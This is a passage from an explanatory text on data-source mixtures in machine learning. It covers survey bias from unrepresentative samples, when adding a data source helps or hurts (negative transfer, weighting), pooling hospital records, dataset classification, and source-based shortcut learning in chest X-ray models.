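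Now suppose the pollsters double their sample, reaching 1.9% of supporters and 2.1% of everyone else. The estimate is still 47.5%, and the effective sample size is still about 400 because the rise in ρ from 0.005 to 0.007 offsets the doubling of f. A larger sample with the same skew leaves the error unchanged and only shrinks the stated margin of error.

The error would disappear if the pollsters recorded everyone. A machine-learning team can rarely record every case, because most of the cases its model will handle don't exist yet when the team collects its data.

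### Three surveys of the same vaccination campaign

Researchers can't calculate ρ from a dataset alone, because it contains only people who were recorded. They also need the population's true average from another source. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) took this average from official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and compared three online surveys with it.

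| Survey | Typical responses | Where respondents came from | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Addresses with a known email or phone number | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with internet access provided where needed | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey estimated vaccine uptake at 70% when the official figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The official counts were imperfect too, but even if they were off by 5%, the survey's estimate would still be 14 to 20 points too high.

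Bradley and colleagues put that survey's effective sample size in April at less than 10. The effective size also equals (σ/error)², which gives about 9 for May, with σ close to 0.5 and an error of 0.17.

Pollsters usually try to correct a skewed sample by weighting, or counting people from under-represented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. The lack of education weighting can't fully explain the error, though, because the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still 14 points off.

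Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, it overestimated vaccine uptake by 2 points. The Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 points in the same period.

Later comparisons support the warning that a large sample can mislead, but they don't show that small surveys are reliable. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) found an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and 14% for one with 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) compared 34 surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found a median error of 9.8 points. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

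### From averages to prediction rules

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, cite results from Meng and from Bradley and colleagues as evidence that a model may get worse as an unrepresentative training set grows. The results do not establish this, because none of these researchers trained a model, and Meng left individual predictions to a later paper.

A plant-disease classifier must give the right answer for each kind of photograph, rather than estimate the share of all leaves that are diseased. Meng's identity still applies, but separately to each group of photographs that look alike, with the share of diseased leaves in that group as the average. The error then depends on whether, among leaves that look the same, the diseased ones are more likely to enter the dataset.

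Under pure covariate shift, the sources differ only in how often they supply each kind of photograph. Within each group, ρ is therefore zero apart from chance, so the error shrinks as the group grows.

At the plant clinic described earlier, by contrast, a spotted leaf is far more likely to be diseased than one in the field. Collecting more leaves from the clinic would give a more precise estimate of the disease rate among spotted leaves at the clinic, not in the field.

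Even under covariate shift, a skewed sample makes learning slower. Suppose a team fits a straight line to n points and the true relation is a straight line plus noise. The variance of the fitted line at an input x is

(noise variance / n) × (1 + d²)

where d is the distance from x to the average training input, in standard deviations. If the cases in use lie three standard deviations away, the team needs ten times as much data as it would at the average input. That is expensive, but it is a price the team can pay, whereas the pollsters above could not reduce their error at all by doubling the sample.

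This calculation assumes that the model can represent the true rule. Suppose the truth is y = x² and all training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, the best-fitting straight line approaches y = x − 1/6. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, but the right answer is 4, and more data from the same range won't change that. *Striving for data-model efficiency* (2022) suggests that extra data from another group of people has limited value for a similar reason, because once a model has used up its capacity, fitting the second group moves it away from the best rule for the first.

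A more flexible model can fit x² between 0 and 1, but it can also fit countless other curves that match x² there and differ at x = 2, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them. A flexible model therefore needs sources that cover the inputs it will be used on, unless its design happens to favour the right curve. A larger sample can fix thin coverage, but not a complete gap such as the missing photographs of wet leaves. If one photograph in 10,000 showed a wet leaf, a million photographs would contain about 100 of them and ten million about 1,000.

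### How the mix of sources changes the learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Hashimoto (2021), in *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources*, proposed a formula for learning curves that includes the mix of sources. In simplified form, it is

excess loss ≈ C(w) × n^(−α)

Loss measures how bad the predictions are, and excess loss is the amount above the lowest loss the model could achieve on the test distribution. The number of training examples is n, and the mixture weights are w. Plotted against n on logarithmic axes, excess loss forms a straight line for each mixture. Changing the mixture moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, −α.

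If this is right, a team can make up for a poor mixture by using a fixed multiple of the data. If a poor mixture doubles C, the team needs four times as many examples to reach the same loss when α = 0.5, and sixteen times as many when α = 0.25.

Hashimoto fitted the formula to a few training runs and used it to predict others. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in two standard tasks and about 83% in machine translation and question answering. According to Shen and colleagues, the loss in these experiments always fell as n grew, even when the mixture matched the test data poorly.

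This doesn't contradict the wet leaves example. When C is finite, the formula's excess loss approaches zero as the sample grows, so the formula cannot describe a model that stops improving because its sources lack something it needs. It may be a good description of sources that overlap enough for the model to learn something about the target from each.

Kang, Sahu and colleagues (2023) later disputed the shared slope in *Performance Scaling via Optimal Transport*. They argue that α depends on the mixture too, for example because some sources have noisier labels. If so, the mixture that does best with 1,000 examples may not be the best with a million. Their method predicts accuracy at two small sample sizes from a measure of the distance between the training mixture and the target data, then uses the difference between the predictions to estimate a separate slope for each mixture.

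In one test, they fitted several formulas to mixtures in which one source made up less than 55% of the data, then predicted accuracy for mixtures in which that source made up more. Across four datasets, the average error ranged from 2.3 to 27.3 percentage points for Hashimoto's formula and from 0.4 to 7.3 for the more detailed version of their own method. The test varied only the mixture, so it can't show whether the slopes differ.

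In a second, more relevant experiment, Kang and colleagues used 1,000 examples from each of three sources of small photographs, with some wrong labels, to predict accuracy with up to 10,000. Their method's average error was under 2 points, the lowest of the methods they compared. This supports separate slopes, although their method also differs from Hashimoto's in other ways.

Work on language models suggests the same conclusion. *AutoScale* (2024) models how the best mixture of sources changes with the amount of training data, and *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) predicts loss from the mixture, the amount of data and model size together.

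### Inside and outside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of sources is the set of all distributions that a team could produce by mixing them. For the plant-disease team, it contains every blend of archive and farm photographs, from all archive to all farm. The hull therefore includes a target with 5% archive and 95% farm photographs, even if the team trained on a 70:30 mix, but not a target with wet leaves.

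If the target is exactly a mixture of the sources, the model's error on the target is the weighted average of its errors on the sources, Σ vᵢeᵢ, as before. More data will then help as long as they reduce the error on each source that has weight in the target. The training weights affect how quickly those errors fall.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, extend this idea to targets outside the hull. They use a measure of distance based on how differently classifiers behave on two distributions. If ε is the largest distance between any two sources and δ is the distance from the target to the nearest mixture, their upper limits on the target error are:

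- inside the hull: Σ vᵢeᵢ + 2ε + (difference in labelling rules)
- outside the hull: Σ vᵢeᵢ + ε + δ + (difference in labelling rules)

Outside the hull, the vᵢ are the weights of the nearest mixture. The last term is zero under pure covariate shift. More data from the same sources can reduce the eᵢ but does not change ε or δ, which are properties of the distributions. When δ is large, the theory offers no useful guarantee, but the model may still do well because the theory gives only an upper limit on the error.

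Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to tell birds from cats, using photographs that were either upright or rotated by 60 degrees, and tested it at other angles. More training data steadily reduced the error for small rotations, but for large ones the error stayed high and sometimes rose as the training set grew. Pretraining the network on other photographs lowered the error sharply at first, but at 135 degrees the error still rose with more data.

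Results for other kinds of shift were also mixed. Adding more sketches and paintings to the training set quickly reduced the error on cartoons, but in another experiment, adding more drawings and sketches improved a network's performance on graphics only slightly. When the researchers trained on photographs from one well-known collection and tested on another, the error fell steadily whichever collection they trained on, presumably because the two were similar.

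These experiments are stronger evidence that a target's distance from the hull matters than that simply being outside it does. No mixture of upright photographs and photographs rotated by 60 degrees contains any rotated by 30 degrees, so those lie outside the hull, yet the network improved at that angle. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by treating a target as out-of-distribution only if its distance from every mixture exceeds ε. But measuring that distance requires data from the target, so a team that has none can't tell whether more data from its current sources will help.

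## When does adding a source help, and when does it hurt?

A new source reduces random error (variance), but it adds systematic error (bias) if it moves the training distribution away from the target. The source helps if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. If accuracy on the target drops, researchers call this negative transfer.

### Leaves from the next valley

A team wants to know the average leaf length of a crop in one valley. It has measured 100 leaves there, and their lengths have a standard deviation of 10 mm. Growers in the next valley offer m more leaves. Lengths vary just as much there, but the average is 1.6 mm greater, which the team doesn't know. If it pools all the leaves and takes their average, the expected squared error is

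100/(100 + m) + (1.6m/(100 + m))²

The first term is the variance, which shrinks as the total number of leaves grows. The second is the squared bias, which grows with the next valley's share of the pool.

| Leaves from the next valley | Squared error with plain pooling | Squared error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 1.84 | 0.74 |
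| Unlimited | 2.56 | 0.72 |

With plain pooling, the first 24 leaves reduce the error by about 10%. After that, each extra leaf adds more error through bias than it removes by lowering variance. By 64 leaves the gain is gone, and with 400 the error is 84% higher than if the team had added none.

The general rule is easier to see in terms of s, the new source's share of the pool. If σ² is the variance of a single measurement, n the number of target examples and Δ the shift between the two averages, then

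error = (1 − s) × σ²/n + s² × Δ²

Without the new source, the error is σ²/n. Pooling helps as long as the share s is below a limit of (σ²/n)/Δ², which is 39% in this example. The best share is half that limit. If Δ² is at most σ²/n, the limit is 100% or more, so pooling never hurts, however many leaves the growers send. For a team with 100 leaves, this is true of any shift up to 1 mm.

The limit depends on n, so a source that harms one team may be safe for another. A team with 39 leaves of its own could add any number of leaves from the next valley without raising its error. A team with 1,000 could reduce its error by at most 1%, and its error would be higher than without the new leaves once they made up more than 4% of the pool.

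### Weighting the new source

The team can avoid the harm by averaging each valley separately and giving the next valley's average a weight w. The error is then

(1 − w)² × σ²/n + w² × (Δ² + σ²/m)

and the best weight is

w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + Δ² + σ²/m)

With 400 extra leaves, the best weight w is 26%, even though the next valley supplied 80% of the leaves. At the best weight, the error can't rise above 1.00, because the team could always set w to zero.

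But even unlimited leaves from the next valley would only reduce the error to 0.72, which the team could match by measuring 39 more leaves in its own valley. The team also needs a rough estimate of the shift to find the best weight, and it would struggle to measure a shift of 1.6 mm when its own average has a standard error of 1 mm.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, work out what each further record from an imperfect source is worth. If a team weights its sources optimally and already has m records from the imperfect one, the next record is worth about

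1/(qm + 1)²

target records, where q measures how far the source differs from the target. The leaf example follows the same formula with q = Δ²/σ² = 0.0256. The first leaf from the next valley is worth almost as much as a local one, the 40th about a quarter as much, and the 401st less than a hundredth. If leaves from the next valley cost a quarter of the price of local ones, the team should buy about 39 and then spend the rest of its budget at home.

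So far, the team's existing data have come from the target itself. When the existing data come from elsewhere, a new source can reduce bias as well as variance. If the team's own leaves were on average 1.6 mm too short for the region it cares about, and the new ones 1.6 mm too long, an equal mixture would have no bias.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler use a "data usefulness coefficient" between 0 and 1 to predict the share of avoidable error that a new source would remove. The coefficient is high if the source differs from the team's current data in the same direction as the target does. In their examples, a team that has nursing-home records and wants a model for children's hospitals would gain from adding records from all kinds of hospitals. A team that has records from the whole United States and wants a model for New York City would gain little from adding records from other cities.

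A team can estimate the coefficient from averages of features such as age and education, before collecting any outcomes. To test this, Zhang and Rothenhäusler predicted Californians' incomes from 30 Californian survey responses and 1,000 from another state. The coefficient indicated that New York and New Jersey would be more useful sources than Pennsylvania and Ohio, and data from the first two did give better predictions. Whichever state they added, optimal weighting did at least as well on average as plain pooling.

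The method assumes that sources differ through many small random changes, so sources whose features differ a lot should also differ a lot in how those features relate to outcomes. This assumption would fail for two clinics that have similar patients but label their data differently.

### The same curve in trained classifiers

In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) proved that a classifier's error can also fall and then rise as a team adds data from another source. Their proof is an example with two classes, which have averages of −5 and +5 and a standard deviation of 10 each. The classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages it observes. In the other source, both classes are shifted by 1.6.

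With 100 target examples, the squared error of the threshold follows exactly the same formula as for the leaves. De Silva and colleagues put the lowest classification error at 28 added examples, close to the 24 that minimise the squared error. But the effect on accuracy is tiny, since by their formula the classifier mislabels 30.94% of target cases without the other source, 30.93% at best, and 31.02% with 400 added examples. So although the proof shows that the pattern can occur, it doesn't show that the effect matters in practice.

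They then looked for the pattern in neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network on 100 upright photographs of birds and cats and added rotated ones. With small rotations, the error on upright photographs kept falling as they added more. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, it fell at first and then rose. The same happened with blurred photographs of frogs and horses, where light blur helped throughout but heavy blur eventually did harm. Adding sketches of animals to photographs also eventually did harm.

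Not every shift caused harm. CINIC-10 combines the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories. When De Silva and colleagues added its ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 training set, the error on CIFAR-10 fell steadily, though more slowly than when they added more CIFAR-10 photographs. This fits the rule from the leaf example that pooling never hurts when the shift is small enough.

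The size of the target dataset mattered too. The initial fall in error was clearest with few target examples. With more target examples, the fall shrank or disappeared, and in some experiments adding data from the other source raised error from the start. De Silva and colleagues suggest that the extra data still added bias but had little variance left to remove.

In a harder test, the researchers tried three common remedies. The target task was telling birds from cats, and the added photographs showed ships and trucks. They trained on randomly altered images, pretrained on 14,000 other photographs of birds and cats, and tuned the training settings on target images. The first two remedies lowered the overall error, but with all three the error still rose as they added photographs of ships and trucks.

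Weighting the two sources removed the rise, in line with a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues on training with weighted sources. The best weight on the target data was close to but never exactly 1, so even very different images were slightly useful. When the added images far outnumbered the target images, a random training batch would contain hardly any target images, so the researchers also had to reserve half or three quarters of each batch for the target.

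This solution requires a team to know which source each example came from and to have spare target data for choosing the weight. A team that records where its data came from can meet the first requirement with little effort.

### Adding one hospital's patients to another's

Shen and colleagues studied the same decision with hospital records. From a public database of intensive-care stays in the United States, they chose 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. They used 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They trained over 28,000 models to predict which patients would die, using logistic regression, a method based on decision trees, and a neural network for sequences.

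Adding a second hospital's patients doubled the training set, but the effect on AUC varied. With logistic regression, for example, adding data from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. A hospital's own patients weren't always the best training data either. At one hospital, training on another hospital's patients instead of its own raised the AUC by 0.06. The hospital's own 1,500 training patients included only about 30 deaths, because just 1.9% of its patients had died, against 5–10% elsewhere.

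To predict which hospitals would be useful, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart. They then ran it on the candidate hospital's records, and their distance score is the average probability it gave that a record came from the candidate. The score is around 0.5 if the two hospitals are too alike to tell apart and close to 1 if they are easy to distinguish. Scores from 50 records per comparison had a correlation of 0.955 with scores from 2,000, so the method needs little data.

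They then used the score to choose three hospitals to add to hospital 199, which increased its training set from 1,500 to 6,000 patients:

| Training data for logistic regression | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| With the three furthest hospitals | 0.826 |

The order matches the distance score's prediction, but the differences are small. If 5–10% of a hospital's patients die, a test set of 400 contains 20 to 40 deaths, and an AUC near 0.84 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.06. Shen and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging over repeated runs. Comparing models on the same patients reduces it further, but a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUC at one hospital is still weak evidence.

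Across all pairs of hospitals, the score only roughly predicted the change in AUC, with a correlation of −0.30, which explains about 9% of the variation. The correlation was statistically significant, but the usual test overstates significance here because each hospital appears in many pairs. The change in AUC was also measured when another hospital's data *replaced* a hospital's own, rather than being added to them. The effects of replacing and adding data had a correlation of 0.47, so a hospital whose data are a poor substitute is often, but not always, a poor addition.

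Differences between hospitals in their mix of ages, sexes and races, or in the death rates of these groups, did not significantly predict the change in AUC, although racial composition was borderline. This is a reason to be wary of choosing partner hospitals because their patients look similar in a summary table.

The type of model also mattered. At one hospital, adding data from even the three furthest hospitals slightly improved the neural network's AUC. The network may have been flexible enough to fit both groups of patients.

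Results for subgroups of patients were mixed. At hospital 443, adding the three closest hospitals raised the lowest subgroup accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 and reduced the gap between the best and worst subgroups from 0.329 to 0.050. At hospital 199, the same strategy lowered the lowest subgroup accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500 and widened the gap from 0.198 to 0.448. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason. In a subgroup of four patients, one extra mistake would lower accuracy by 0.25, which is the whole drop at hospital 199.

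The hospital experiments cover a single prediction task, but Shen and colleagues also tested the idea on larger samples of census data. They trained models to predict income levels in South Dakota using data from 4,000 residents, then added 12,000 Californians to the training data. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5–3.5% for four of the five model types, the exception being XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A closely related tree-based method did lose accuracy, so flexibility alone doesn't explain which models keep their accuracy.

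On a test set drawn from both states, adding the California data made the same models more accurate. The accuracy of logistic regression, for example, rose from 76.8% to 78.4%. Whether the California data helped therefore depended on the population the model was meant for. Geographic distance was also a poor guide to which data would help, since data from Louisiana helped as much as data from a mixture of states near South Dakota.

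### How much data the target already has

A larger hospital study supports the idea that outside data matter most when local data are scarce. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. It compared models trained on one system's full data with models trained on data from all three systems.

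Pooling raised the average AUC by only 0.002 to 0.013, depending on the type of model. At the University of Chicago, which had the smallest dataset, pooling made the training set more than five times as large but raised the best model's AUC by 0.004. LightGBM's AUC, from the tree-based method that Shen and colleagues had also used, fell by 0.003 at two of the three systems and rose by 0.011 at the third. The decreases are well within the margin of error, so they are better evidence of no benefit than of harm.

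Burkhart and colleagues then reduced the amount of local training data. When there were few local patients, a model trained only on the other two systems generally beat a local one. Local models matched it after roughly 3,000 examples, though the number varied by hospital and measure. This may help explain why some additions were so useful in the study by Shen and colleagues, where each hospital had only 1,500 training patients.

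Data from the target hospital can also be essential. Miao and Sankaran (2022) trained tumour detectors on the Camelyon17 tissue images, using a method that repeatedly adds a batch from one source and favours sources that have improved accuracy on the target. With hospital 5 as the target, accuracy settled between 80% and 90% if the sources included other images from hospital 5, and between 60% and 75% if they did not. A modest number of these images was enough, as long as the method could give them a large weight. With hospital 1 as the target, leaving out its images made no obvious difference.

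A small local sample helps little when it is pooled with much more data from other sources. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, simulated four source hospitals with 1,500 patients each, two similar to the target hospital and two different. When the hospitals differed strongly, adding as many as 150 patients from the target hospital to the pool barely improved the predictions.

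Their alternative trains a separate set of models for each hospital and for the pool, then uses the target patients to weight the models. In a simulation with moderate differences between hospitals and 25 target patients, its error was 0.016, against 0.028 for models trained on the target patients alone. With 150 target patients, the errors were 0.006 and 0.008. Outside data again helped more when the target hospital had fewer patients.

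Bayly and colleagues also tested the method on 1,850 people with mild cognitive impairment at ten Alzheimer's centres, predicting who would develop dementia and when. The method matched or beat plain pooling at nine of the ten centres. The test groups were small, with about 37 people at the smallest centre, so the overall pattern is more informative than any one centre's result.

### Choosing sources without target data

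In Bayly and colleagues' simulation, the weighted method lost its advantage over plain pooling when there were no data from target patients. It did no better than pooling when hospitals were similar and worse when they differed strongly, with an error of 0.103 against 0.080. The method could still choose weights that worked well for the source hospitals, but those weights were not chosen to suit the target.

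*Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with models that detect an eye disease. The researchers trained models on two datasets, separately and together, and tested them on a third. Models trained on both had an average AUC of 0.695, which was 0.048 below that of models trained on the better source alone and 0.034 above that of models trained on the worse one. Identifying the better source would have required labels from the target dataset, so a team without them might still pool the sources to avoid the risk of picking the worse one.

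*Multi-Source Multi-View Graph Domain Adaptation with Hyperbolic Residual Encoding* (2026), a study of depression and brain scans, also found that pooling scans from two sites did not consistently improve accuracy at other sites for methods designed for a single source.

Pooling data sources can hurt performance, especially if a source supplies only one of the labels. When Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) added abnormal scans from two outside collections to a breast-screening dataset, the AUC on screening patients fell from 0.737 to between 0.620 and 0.644 (*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*).

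## Do models learn to recognise the source instead of the task?

Models can often identify which source an example came from, even when people can't. This becomes a problem when a label is more common at one source than at another, because the source then helps to predict the label. A model can then learn a shortcut, which is a prediction rule that relies on a link found in the training data but not in the task itself. Experiments on chest X-rays give good evidence that some models learn shortcuts based on the source.

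### Name That Dataset

Researchers use dataset classification to measure how recognisable sources are. They mix examples from several datasets and train a model to predict which dataset each example came from.

Torralba and Efros introduced the test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve photo collections. It identified the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

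Some of the collections had obviously different subjects, such as city streets or single objects, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test on cars cropped from five collections. The classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden by other objects.

Later collections were much larger and more varied, but even easier to tell apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used three of them: YFCC, with 100 million photographs from Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with a billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, a neural network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.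 Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples.

Even a version of the network with only 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, reached 72.4% accuracy. Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%.

A control experiment with three fake datasets, all drawn at random from YFCC, ruled out memorisation. The network could memorise which fake dataset each training image came from, as long as there weren't too many images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. To recognise the source of new images from the real collections, it must therefore have learned something that the images in each collection have in common.

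### Content or image resolution?

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the same three collections and trained a new classifier each time, to find out what the network had learned.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing: 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
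| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| A map of what each pixel shows, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| The image's pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The image's average colour | 48.5% |

The caption result is the best evidence that the collections differ in content, because captions contain no pixel-level information. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues connect these differences to how the collections were made. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users mostly upload personal photographs and landscapes. DataComp's makers kept web images that resembled those in ImageNet, which probably favoured pictures of single objects.

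In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that most of the accuracy comes from image resolution instead. The collections store images at different sizes, and shrinking them all to one size for training leaves faint traces of the original size. Liu and He had tried to exclude such technical clues by blurring the images, adding noise or reducing them to 32 by 32 pixels, but their network still reached at least 68% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes mainly disrupt other clues, such as colour and file compression, and that traces of resolution can survive them.

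To test this, they trained three networks to tell the collections apart and then gave them computer-generated textures. At a width of 100 pixels, where DataComp's images outnumber the others, the networks assigned 75–83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a width more typical of CC, the networks assigned 49–57% to CC. The textures had no content, so the networks must have been using resolution.

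A second experiment is harder to interpret. Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again, and trained networks on the difference between the result and the original. These networks reached 88–89%, slightly more than networks trained on the images themselves. The researchers treat the differences as traces of resizing, but they also contain the fine detail that shrinking removed, including the edges of objects.

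As an alternative, Saleknia and Sabokrou propose grouping the images by content without using the dataset names. They represented each image with DINOv2, a model trained to give similar outputs for differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture, and used an algorithm to divide the images into three clusters. Even with the best possible matching of clusters to collections, only 47% of images were in the cluster matched to their own collection. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that dataset classification greatly overstates how much the collections differ in content.

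But a simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions reached 67%. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the gap to traces of resolution in the descriptions. To show that such traces exist, they enlarged DataComp images with an AI tool that left the content unchanged. The classifier told the enlarged copies from the originals 77% of the time, while clustering did no better than guessing.

Clustering can also miss real differences in content, because the most prominent groups it finds, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, may not be the ones that separate the collections. Using captions, which carry almost no information about resolution, Zeng and colleagues identified the right collection 64% of the time, so 47% probably understates how well content identifies a collection. But Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments show that a score of 85% can't be taken as a measure of content either.

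### Web text

Text datasets are recognisable too, even when they come from the same crawl. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, three datasets used to train language models. All three come from Common Crawl, with duplicates removed and poor pages filtered out by similar rules. A small language model still identified the right dataset for 74.8% of passages. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose from, it was right 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

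Formatting explains part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell from 87% to 72%. A method that used only how often each word appeared reached 63%. When another AI model reworded every passage, accuracy was still 80%, and it fell to 66% when the instructions also discouraged unnecessary formatting. No single feature accounts for the differences, and small choices in filtering and text extraction were enough to create them.

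These differences carry over into the models trained on the data. Mansour and Heckel generated text with three language models, each trained on a different collection, then used a classifier trained only on the original collections to predict each passage's source. The classifier was correct for 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% of the original ones.

### What a high score means

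A dataset classifier's accuracy gives a minimum for how much two sources differ. Suppose it sees equal numbers of examples from each and is right a fraction a of the time. Then there is some kind of example whose share differs between the two sources by at least

2a − 1

With 88% accuracy, this is 0.76. The examples in question are the passages that the classifier assigns to C4, and their share of C4 must be 76 percentage points higher than their share of FineWeb.

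The calculation doesn't show whether the difference matters for any other task. If one hospital prints its name in the corner of every X-ray, a classifier can tell its images from another hospital's with 100% accuracy, even if the patients are identical. A low score doesn't rule out differences, because a weak classifier may miss some that a better one would find. Shen and colleagues used the same kind of test to choose partner hospitals, but it only roughly predicted the effect on accuracy.

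Training on one source and testing on another can show whether the difference matters. Mansour and Heckel did this with small language models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On FineWeb passages, the model trained on FineWeb scored 34.4 and the one trained on C4 scored 39.2. A model trained on an equal mixture of seven collections, with no more text in total, scored 34.8. On two outside benchmarks, the model trained on the mixture did better than those trained on any single collection.

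Liu and He found the same pattern with images. Models did best on the collection they were trained on, but those trained on a mixture of all six did best on average, so pooling recognisable sources helped here. However, these models learned from the text or images alone, with no separate labels that they could have predicted by recognising the source.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Pooling labelled data can create a link between source and label that neither source contains on its own. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with four public collections of chest X-rays. Effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, appears in 40.3% of the X-rays in one collection, CheXpert, and 6.0% of those in another, PadChest.

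Suppose a team pools 10,000 X-rays from each:

| Source | Effusion | No effusion |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 4,028 | 5,972 |
| PadChest | 599 | 9,401 |

CheXpert supplies 87% of the X-rays with an effusion but only 39% of those without one. A model that ranked images only by source, with CheXpert above PadChest, would have an AUC of (1 + 0.87 − 0.39)/2, or 0.74, on a test set with the same mixture. Within either collection, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

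A real model is more likely to combine the source with what the lungs look like. Suppose a certain shadow is three times as common on X-rays with an effusion as on those without. The calculation used for the plant clinic's spotted leaves then gives a patient with that shadow a 67% probability of having an effusion in CheXpert and 16% in PadChest. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would report an effusion for the CheXpert patient but not for the PadChest patient, although the shadows are identical.

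On the pooled data, these are the most accurate predictions available from the shadow and the source, so ordinary training rewards a model for learning them. They are less accurate for patients who differ from the majority at their hospital, such as PadChest patients who do have an effusion. At a third hospital, the prediction could depend on which of the two collections its X-rays resemble.

### A high score at two hospitals

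Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used X-rays from three sources with very different rates of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of images were positive, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a hospital network in Indiana. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for detecting pneumonia.

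They trained networks on each of the two larger sources and on both together:

| Tested on | Trained on NIH | Trained on Mount Sinai | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.717 | 0.733 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.695 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that pooled images from the two. But within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The high pooled score came largely from ranking Mount Sinai patients with pneumonia above NIH patients without it, which a network can do by recognising the hospital.

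Pooling doesn't seem to have made the network worse at Indiana, where it had the highest AUC of the three networks. But Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the network's true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The clearer danger is that a buyer would see the AUC of 0.931 and expect similar performance at a new hospital.

The hospitals differed in many ways besides how common pneumonia was, so Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. In one group, the rate was 5% at both hospitals, while in others it was roughly ten times as high at one hospital as at the other. The unequal rates raised the AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks were using the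 hospital to predict pneumonia, because the researchers had changed little except the link between hospital and disease.

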